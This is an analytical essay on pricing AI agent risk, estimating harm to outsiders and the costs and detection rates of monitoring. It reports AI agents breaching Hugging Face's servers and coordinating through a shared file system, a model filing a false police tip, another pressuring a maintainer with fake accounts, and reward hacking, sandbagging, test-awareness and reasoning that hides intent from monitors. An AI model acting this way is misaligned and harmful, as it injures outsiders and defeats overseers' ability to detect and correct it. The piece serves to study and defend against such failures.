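An insurer can reward good monitoring only if it can measure an agent's risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it from traces, the records of each action an agent takes. The paper prices each combination of customer, task and trace, because the same agent might do no damage in a test system but a great deal in a bank.

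Fixed rules first sort each action into a type, such as reading a file, deleting data or moving money. The rules then score the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Finally, the method combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim, E[*L*]. The premium is

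*P* = (1 + *θ*)·E[*L*] + *λ*·CVaR<sub>95</sub>(*L*)

Here *θ* is a percentage markup, CVaR<sub>95</sub> is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, and *λ* sets how much the insurer charges for that risk.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, charging every customer the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per task, and pricing from traces reduced it to $569. With a single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. The low-risk customers would then leave, raising the price for everyone else.

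Using the traces to decide which tasks to stop or send for review reduced losses, which accurate prices alone did not prevent. On the real traces, this screening cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent, to $3,100. It required reviewing 18.8 percent of tasks, compared with 51.3 percent for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same result.

These dollar figures depend on rules that the researchers wrote, because no insurer's records of claims against agents were available. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels, which confirmed that the rules were reasonable but not that the losses were the right size. The $569 error therefore measures how closely the prices match the researchers' loss model. The underlying risk score was also a weak predictor of real failures. Given one failed and one successful coding task, it would rank the failed one as riskier about 64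 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess.

Better prices didn't guarantee that the insurer could pay, either. With *λ* at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 24 percent of the simulations. Raising *λ* to 1 increased this to 80 percent, but fewer customers bought cover.

The method starts from the customer's assets, so it includes harm to outsiders only if the policy covers their claims and somebody adds that harm to the estimate. It also works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because the insurer needs many comparable traces. Xu and colleagues advise against ordinary insurance for agents that explore freely or create new goals as they work.

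## Whether the harm AI agents do to outsiders can be estimated

Operators who follow the cost-benefit or disproportion rule, courts that set damages, and even insurers that price an agent from records of its behaviour all need an estimate of the harm the agent might do to outsiders. The fixed-share rule doesn't require this estimate, and the targeting rule only requires an operator to know which actions are more dangerous than others. If nobody can estimate the harm to outsiders, the cost-benefit, disproportion and liability rules can't produce the right budget.

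### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents computer-security problems to solve in an isolated environment, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, all without being told to.

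The intrusion began on July 11, and Hugging Face found and stopped it within days. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until July 20. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how far the behaviour had spread. Since the victim noticed the harm before the operator did, an estimate based only on operators' records could miss a good deal of harm to outsiders.

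Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. But the company had to replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and have staff work around the clock. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, it also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because staff could not always tell harmless leftovers of the test from malicious software. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's gives a cost for the harm.

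The only large sum that Hugging Face has mentioned was a request for computing power, not an estimate of its loss. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against such attacks. TechSpot points out that he wanted this and more transparency instead of damages. A group called LASST has sued, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that it wants a court to prevent a repeat. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A court could decide the case without calculating what the breach cost.

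OpenAI's own loss is a little easier to estimate. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that the company spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Three infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million. That range leaves out delayed training runs and damage to the company's reputation. It may also overstate the extra spending, because OpenAI could have taken the processors from its existing research budget.

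IBM's annual study of data breaches, which Darapaneni and colleagues cite, is one rough guide to the outsiders' loss. It put the average cost to a breached organisation at $4.44 million in 2025. The table below shows the external-loss ratio, γ, calculated separately from that figure, a guess of $1 million and the $100 million request.

| Assumed loss to outsiders | γ if OpenAI lost $15 million | γ if OpenAI lost $4 million |
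|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| $4.44 million | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| $100 million | 6.7 | 25 |

The middle row is probably closest, although rebuilding a third of a company's infrastructure may cost more than an average breach. The full range is too wide to base a budget on. In the Gordon-Loeb model, the ceiling on monitoring spending passes 100 percent of the firm's own expected loss when γ reaches 1.72, and these estimates fall on both sides of that value.

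One incident also isn't enough to estimate the average γ. If the agents had broken into a hospital instead, OpenAI's investigation might have cost about the same, but the outsiders' loss could have been a hundred times larger.

### A false police tip and an attack on a software project

Also in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was classed as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of this kind and calls their impact minimal.

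If an officer spent ten minutes on the tip at $60 an hour, the police lost $10. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must have cost it far more. The γ for this incident is therefore close to zero, even though the tip could only hurt outsiders. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. If one false tip in 1,000 did $100,000 of harm, that would add $100 to the average loss per tip, ten times the loss from this one.

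The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a July test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. At most, the maintainer lost some time.

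It isn't clear how to calculate γ here, even in principle, because the answer depends on who counts as the operator. The institute ran the test, so it was the operator, and anything Anthropic spent on its own investigation counts as an outsider's loss. But if we treat Anthropic as the operator because it made the model, that spending moves to the other side of the ratio.

The institute also replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make attacks less frequent, though newer Claude models attacked less. Replaying a scenario can measure how often a model misbehaves in it, which a single incident can't. But to estimate the harm, an operator would also need to know how often that situation arises in ordinary work and how much damage would follow.

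All three incidents took place during testing or a developer's internal use. They show that agents can harm outsiders, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a customer-service or purchasing agent does so with its normal safeguards on.

### The loss data that exist

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor rely heavily on press reports. They are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they generally don't record what an incident cost or how many actions agents took without incident. They therefore can't be used to calculate an average loss per action.

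Insurers have contributed little to these estimates so far, and Xu and colleagues had no claims records to use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and cyber insurance among the legal and financial risks that autonomous agents create for companies.

IBM's study found that breaches cost about $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use outside the organisation's control, than at those with little. One breach in six involved an attacker who used AI. These figures mostly concern people who misuse AI or adopt it carelessly, not agents that make mistakes on their own. The $670,000 is also a cost to the breached organisation, which is often the system's owner rather than an outsider.

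The number a monitoring budget needs most is the one that Darapaneni and colleagues found missing, the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Their own model shows why it matters. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one, *a* the share of actions that nobody reviews, and *β* a measure of how fast errors spread through unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is

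*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

This is lowest when

*a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*)

provided that *a*\* falls between 0 and 1. Suppose a review costs $1 and *β* is 1.5. If an unreviewed action does 30 cents of harm on average, the operator should leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed. If outsiders lose another 30 cents that the operator forgot to count, *h* is 60 cents and the right share falls to 22 percent. The operator should then review 78 percent of actions instead of 22 percent.

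Darapaneni and colleagues suggest logging an agent's actions for a week and classifying each as correct or harmful. This would measure common, minor errors well but reveal little about rare ones. When *n* independent actions include no serious accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 actions without a serious accident, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that takes a million actions a year would cause 300 serious accidents.

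### Why incident counts mislead

That calculation assumes that each action fails independently of the others, but agents' failures are often correlated. Most of a thousand employees will read a document correctly and the rest will misread it in different ways, whereas a thousand copies of the same model tend to misread it in the same way. Each copy then repeats the mistake until somebody corrects the document or stops the agents.

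Suppose one company runs 1,000 agents that fail independently, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year. Another runs 1,000 agents that share a hidden fault, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of making all of them fail together. Both should expect an average of one failure a year. Over ten years, the first will almost certainly see several failures. The second has a 99 percent chance of seeing none, and until the shared fault causes a failure, its agents will look much safer than the first company's.

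In the Hugging Face breach, errors spread among agents through a shared file system, which they used as a message board although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages there, 700 of which joined the attack. They joined gradually, as some agents passed on what others had found. A database would probably count this as one incident, while a count of misbehaving agents would give 700, and neither number measures how likely another attack is.

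Failures also cluster in particular kinds of work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved. An operator who tested the agents only on problems they could solve would have seen little sign of trouble.

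The number of reported incidents also depends on which companies look for them, since a company that never searches will report none. Anthropic found three similar cases involving its own models when it searched its records in response to the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed such behaviour. The law may not require companies to report incidents, either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, which OpenAI never intended to release.

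### When one rare loss dominates the average

Even a complete record of past incidents could leave out most of the expected loss. Suppose a company's agents can cause three kinds of harm to outsiders:

| Kind of harm | How often | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 100 a year | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Serious accident | 1-in-10 chance a year | $1 million | $100,000 |
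| Catastrophe | 1-in-10,000 chance a year | $10 billion | $1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 83 percent of the $1.2 million total. But the company has a 99.9 percent chance of going ten years without one, and the average loss in its records would then be about $200,000 a year, a sixth of the true figure.

Pooling records from many companies helps less than it might seem. If 1,000 similar companies each went ten years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one at each company could still be 3 in 10,000, three times the figure in the table. That calculation also assumes the companies' agents fail independently, which is unlikely if most of the agents use the same few models.

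### What society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe

Economists have tried to set a budget for the most extreme case, in which AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humans. Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from a value of about $10 million per statistical life. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent chance of dying, which is more than a year of US GDP per person ($86,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 6 to 12 percent of income a year, if the spending removes the risk completely.

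Since spending may remove only part of the risk, Jones also builds a model. Society has income *y* and spends *x* of it on safety, leaving *y* − *x* to consume. The probability of catastrophe is *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. *V* is the value of the future if people survive, and *β* now discounts that value because it comes later. Society chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)]*βV*

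where *u* is the benefit people get from consumption. At the best level of spending,

−*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*/*u*′(*y* − *x*) = 1

The fraction is the value of a life in dollars, and −*δ*′(*x*) is how much spending one more dollar per person lowers the chance of dying. This is the cost-benefit rule with everyone's life as the loss.

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by consumption shows that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the remaining risk, times the value of a life measured in years of consumption, times the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises 1 percent. If the remaining risk is 0.1 percent a year, a life is worth 116 years of consumption, and a 1 percent increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.1 percent, spending should be about 1.2 percent of consumption. If extra spending were only a tenth as effective, the right amount would be about 0.12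 percent.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. This supports the claim that people will pay a lot to avoid such risks, but it doesn't show that AI safety spending would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. If the first dollar reduces the risk too little, the optimal budget in his model is zero.

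Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for very fast growth. They find that the planner would pay large amounts to reduce even a small risk and might choose not to develop the most advanced AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on safety research.

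Growiec and Prettner find that whether the planner should develop the technology depends on how much better life can get. Suppose the future without advanced AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero. If safe AI would raise the value only to 110, because extra wealth adds less and less to people's lives, the planner should refuse any extinction risk above about 9 percent. If there is no limit to how good life can become and safe AI would raise the value to 1,000, the planner should accept a risk of up to 90 percent. Growiec and Prettner reject the unlimited case as unrealistic, but they find that the planner would pay a great deal for safety even then. In the example, this is because lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 when the future is worth 1,000, compared with 1.1 when it is worth 110.

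The studies are about safety spending by the whole of society, much of it on research, so a company can't use them to set its monitoring budget at 1 percent of revenue. That share would also have no connection to what the company's agents do. A better training method can protect every later model that uses it, while an hour of monitoring mainly protects against what the agents do in that hour. The condition for the best budget still applies to a company, which needs to know how much its next dollar lowers the chance of a catastrophe. That is harder to estimate for one company's monitor than for a national research programme.

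### A ceiling on risk instead of a budget

If nobody knows how much safety a dollar buys, a regulator could limit the risk itself and let the cost vary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses a plan to cap at about 1 percent a month the chance that a leading AI company causes an irreversible loss of human control. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposed such a cap. In the worked example, this period lasts 18 months if development runs at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

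The regulator also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise take the lead. It can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. By the end of the period, the monthly risk without any protection would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, with all the company's computing power on safety, each halving takes just under three months, so all of them take about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

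Gan proposes that the company work only on safety first and then develop its models at the original pace. The delay matters less than it seems to because the company's computing power quadruples in a year, after which matching the original pace takes an eighth of it instead of half. The research productivity this plan requires is at most 21 percent above the bare minimum. At that level, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, the plan could be adjusted to reduce customers' loss to as little as 4.1 percent, so good evidence about what safety work achieves is valuable.

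The same idea can apply to monitoring. Suppose a regulator caps the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, and a company's agents would have a 1-in-1,000 chance without monitoring. To meet the cap, the monitor has to catch 90 percent of the dangerous events. If it catches only 60 percent, the chance is 4 in 10,000, and the company has to improve the monitor or cut the agents' work by about three-quarters. A company with a fixed monitoring budget could keep operating at four times the permitted risk.

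With a ceiling on the risk of a catastrophe, nobody has to put a dollar value on the catastrophe, but somebody still has to estimate its probability. In Gan's model, independent assessors do this. An assessor who has never seen a catastrophe has no record to use in checking whether the monthly risk is 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

### Rough ranges and invented probabilities

Supporters of estimation can reply that a decision about monitoring often doesn't need a precise figure. In the earlier example, the first scan is worth buying if the expected loss is more than $80,000 a year, because it costs $40,000 and prevents half of that loss. Suppose the company can say only that its agents' ordinary accidents cost everyone between $200,000 and $5 million a year. The scan is worth buying anywhere in that range, so spending nothing would be a mistake, and so would spending more than $5 million. The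 range doesn't settle whether to buy the second scan, which is worth its cost only if the expected loss is above $375,000, or the human re-reading, which is worth its cost only above $1.5 million.

Some conclusions about catastrophes also hold when the assumed probability changes a lot. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from work on stronger models. The answer depends on what share of a company's computing power can go to customers once development is finished, and the threshold for that share is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent or 25 percent. The benefit of extra safety work does change with the probability. For the same loss of service to customers, it lowers a 75 percent chance to 51 percent and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. Gan describes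 all these numbers as results of a scenario built on judgments, not as estimates of the real risk.

Critics answer that an invented probability can justify any budget if the loss is large enough. At $14.2 million per death, an accident that killed a million people would be a loss of $14.2 trillion. If a company's agents have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it each year, the expected annual loss is $14,200, but if the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $14.2 million. Nobody could tell from accident records which probability is right, so people can choose one that supports the budget they want, including an operator who wants no monitoring and chooses one in a trillion.

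The break-even method that Stewart and Mueller applied to air marshals doesn't solve this problem. A $100,000 monitor that halved the chance of such an accident would justify its cost if that chance were above about 1 in 71 million a year. Stewart and Mueller could compare their results with decades of hijackings, but nobody can say whether the chance for a company's agents is above or below 1 in 71 million.

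The critics' objection holds for catastrophes but is much weaker for ordinary harm such as wrong orders, leaked data and clean-up work. Those losses are frequent enough for a company to measure if it keeps records and asks the people affected what they lost. An operator could base its monitoring budget on them and deal with catastrophes separately, by limiting what the agents can do. An agent that can't reach a bank's payment system can't empty the bank's accounts, however likely it would be to try. These limits can fail, though, as when OpenAI wrongly believed it had cut its test agents off from the internet.

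## What monitoring AI agents costs and how much harm it prevents

Even if an operator knew exactly how much harm its agents would do, it would still need to know how much of that harm a monitor prevents at a given cost. AI companies have published more about the cost of monitoring than about how much harm it prevents.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's August 2026 figure for monitoring overhead is roughly 20 percent of inference, which is the computing a model uses to produce its output, not the computing used to train it. OpenAI says the share varies substantially between types of work.

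The company requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, such as a program for running code, during tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It requires monitoring of all tool use for Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released. Its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools.

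Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. By October, the system had four automatic layers followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

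OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets both targets, an agent could continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

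An OpenAI spokesperson said the cost of monitoring came from internal research and the company would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not say what share of its computing it monitors. If the share is 10 percent, monitoring adds about 2 percent to the company's total computing, and if it is half, about 10 percent.

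OpenAI reported the 20 percent as a cost. It did not derive the figure from an estimate of expected harm or explain why 20 percent would be better than 10 or 40. Another operator can use the figure as a rough estimate of what one monitoring design costs, but not as evidence of how much it should spend.

### A cheap check on everything and a costly check on a few

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes programs that check whether a conversation with its model Claude is helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 23.7 percent to computing costs, and the new one adds about 1 percent. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent.

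Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A cheap classifier screens every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a better, more expensive classifier. In the first two-stage version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and sent it about 10 percent of conversations.

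Suppose the expensive check costs 3 cents per conversation and the cheap one 1 cent. For a million conversations, the costs are:

| Design | Cheap check | Expensive check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on everything | None | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cheap classifier, passing on 10% | $10,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| Internal probe, passing on 5.5% | Almost nothing | $1,650 | $1,650 |

In the second row, the low-compute check accounts for 77 percent of the compute because it runs on everything. The researchers therefore replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on internal activity the model has already produced. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Switching to the probe cut compute by a factor of about eight. A more efficient version of the high-compute classifier had already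 cut that classifier's compute by a factor of three.

Both percentages depend on Anthropic's baselines. The 1 percent is relative to the computing used by Claude Opus 4, so the same compute-intensive classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less computing. The fall in refusals is also smaller in the researchers' own comparison, where the older design refused 0.073 percent of requests instead of 0.38 percent.

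| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One expensive classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The researchers paid people to try to get dangerous answers out of the guarded models. An attack counted as serious if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The cheapest system appears to be the hardest to defeat, but that estimate is based on one successful attack in 198,000 attempts. Even if the system were no better than the older design, testers would have about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one weakness, assuming the attempts were independent.

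These costs don't transfer directly to AI agents. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous whoever asks for them, but deleting a database may be what its owner wanted. Judging an agent's action often requires information about what the owner allowed and what the agent did earlier. A cheap first check will therefore either miss more harm or pass more actions on to the next check. If the probe in the example had to pass on half of all conversations, the cost would rise from $1,650 to $15,000.

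OpenAI's system also begins with a cheap check of internal activity, but it costs far more than 1 percent. The company's August statement doesn't include a cost breakdown that would explain the difference. Operators that rent a model usually can't see its internal activity, so they depend on the provider for this kind of check.

### Staff time and delay

Neither company's percentage includes the cost of the people who handle alerts. To answer alerts within 30 minutes, a company needs someone on call at all hours. This cost is fixed, so it is the greatest burden for small operators.

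False alarms also stop useful work. If one false alarm a week pauses a group of agents for three hours, the group loses 1.8 percent of its working time. That is nearly twice the computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers, so an operator that compared monitors only on computing overhead could choose the wrong one.

OpenAI has had much longer interruptions. For two weeks, or about 4 percent of a year, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some of that delay came from improving security rather than monitoring. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considered its own safeguards strong enough that it did not need to pause.

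Investigating a serious incident costs even more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the records of the Hugging Face breach. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the money also paid for analysing 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board.

### What OpenAI's monitor caught

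METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measuring how well a monitor performs could show how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. Few such measurements come from real use, but OpenAI published some in March 2026 from its monitoring of internal coding agents.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of records of agents' work over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent covertly pursuing its own goals.

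Human review is cheap at this rate of alerts. If each alert took an hour to review at $100 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 would cost $100,000 for tens of millions of records. But a small number of alerts could mean either that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior.

OpenAI's main evidence against the second possibility is that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This evidence is weak because employees tend to notice obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents cause 1,000 harmful events and employees report only the 100 obvious ones. A monitor that catches those 100 and 180 of the 900 hidden events has flagged everything employees reported, but it has caught only 28 percent of the harmful events.

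A small number of reported cases also leaves the detection rate uncertain. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor had caught them all, its true detection rate on cases of that kind could still be as low as about 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

This difference can decide whether a monitor that costs $200,000 a year is worth buying. At a detection rate of 80 percent, the monitor pays for itself if the agents' expected loss is above $250,000 a year. At 28 percent, that loss has to exceed about $714,000 a year.

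The monitor also checked actions after the agents had taken them, so some correct alerts would have come too late to prevent harm. If a monitor flags 80 percent of harmful events but half of those alerts come too late, it flags only 40 percent in time. Faster checking can therefore prevent more harm even if the monitor flags no more harmful events.

Coverage also limits the detection rate, since a perfect monitor that covers only half of the dangerous activity can catch only half of the harm. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that their exercise for METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, before later changes.

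### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Hall and Thompson provide better evidence on how often AI monitors catch misbehaviour and how often they raise false alarms. They gave AI models records of agents' work. METR's human reviewers had labelled some of these records for misbehaviour. Some agents had cheated on a task to get a good score (reward hacking), and others had hidden their abilities (sandbagging).

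The strongest AI auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5 percent of harmless records. The sandbagging result is less reliable because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its written reasoning. An agent that sabotaged work without being told to might leave different signs.

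The cost of a 5 percent false-alarm rate depends on how common misbehaviour is. The table assumes a million records, a detection rate of 80 percent, and ten minutes of human review per alert at $60 an hour.

| Records with misbehaviour | Real cases caught | False alarms | Review cost per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 49,500 | $72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | $634 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 50,000 | $62,500 |

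The total review cost is between $500,000 and $575,000 in every row because most alerts are false. In the last row, the monitor is worth its review cost only if catching a case prevents at least $62,500 of harm on average. An attack on another company's computers could cause that much harm, but a wrongly formatted report could not.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with a 98 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3 percent of records contained misbehaviour. If agents misbehaved less often, there would be more false alarms per real catch.

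A second automatic check can remove many of the false alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose it dismisses 99 percent of them and keeps 90 percent of the real cases. In the middle row, reviewers would then see 500 false alarms and 720 real cases, and the cost of human review per real case would fall from $634 to about $17, plus the cost of the extra computing. This assumes the second check can filter out the first one's mistakes, which is less likely if both use similar models.

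Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet practical where an operator has to catch almost every case. Another obstacle is that two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the records under METR's original instructions, although the researchers suspect that different wording would have worked.

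Internal probes may catch some of these cases more cheaply. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cheating missed by monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, says a second language model is too slow and expensive for this job, but OpenAI's 20 percent suggests a company can afford to use one selectively.

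Goodfire has better support for what it says about human review. It mentions an investigation in which Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. Having people read them all would have cost $4.8 billion at $10 each.

### When a model suspects a test

Operators have few real incidents from which to estimate a monitor's detection rate, and they don't know how many they missed. OpenAI therefore also tests its system by simulating attacks, auditing current activity, and having people try to defeat it.

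Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes measured rates of misbehavior less reliable. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of cases if it thought the work was real, but it suspects a test in 90 percent of trials and always behaves well in those. The measured rate is then 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. An operator that used the measured rate to calculate expected harm would spend too little on monitoring.

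A monitor's measured detection rate could rise or fall if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model might not try to hide misbehaviour that researchers have asked for, which would make the monitor look better than it is. It might also write so much about the test that its reasoning no longer resembles what the monitor would see in ordinary work.

In an earlier study described by The Decoder, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, studied training meant to stop models from pursuing hidden goals. Performance seemed to improve, but the researchers found signs that the models knew they were being tested, which cast doubt on the improvement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses models' awareness of testing together with whether OpenAI's test results hold outside the test.

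Reading a model's reasoning isn't a fully reliable way to catch misbehaviour. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that the technique doesn't remove all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent.

Monitoring real work is valuable partly because it can catch failures that tests before deployment miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, so they paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Counting only the immediate harm prevented would undervalue this monitoring, because it also led to the new tests.

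The value of a monitor also depends on what other safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training models to behave as intended, keeping them in isolated environments and blocking dangerous requests. If agents would cause $500,000 of expected loss a year without isolation, a monitor that prevents 80 percent of it saves $400,000. If isolation already removes 80 percent of the loss, the same monitor saves only $80,000, assuming it prevents the same share of what remains.

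### Why cheaper computing may not lower the share

A fall in the price of computing cuts the cost of agents and their monitors by the same proportion, so the overhead stays the same. If the price falls by 90 percent, an operator that spent $1 million on agents and $200,000 on monitoring would pay $100,000 and $20,000 for the same computing, and the overhead would still be 20 percent. The overhead falls only if the monitor needs less computing relative to the agent, as happened when Anthropic checked fewer conversations in detail and reused the model's internal activity. It could also rise, for example if agents learned to hide misbehaviour and operators needed stronger monitors to find it.

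Staff don't become cheaper when computing does. Suppose the company also spends $50,000 a year on people who review alerts.

| | Now | Computing 90% cheaper | Computing 90% cheaper, ten times as much work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' computing | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Monitors' computing | $200,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Staff reviewing alerts | $50,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitoring as a share of agents' computing | 25% | 70% | 70% |

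The last column assumes that each action produces as many alerts as before and that each alert takes as long to review. If so, the company spends as much on agents as it did originally and ten times as much on reviewers. To keep spending on reviewers at $50,000, it would have to cut alerts per action by 90 percent without missing more harm.

### Whether human checking becomes the scarce cost

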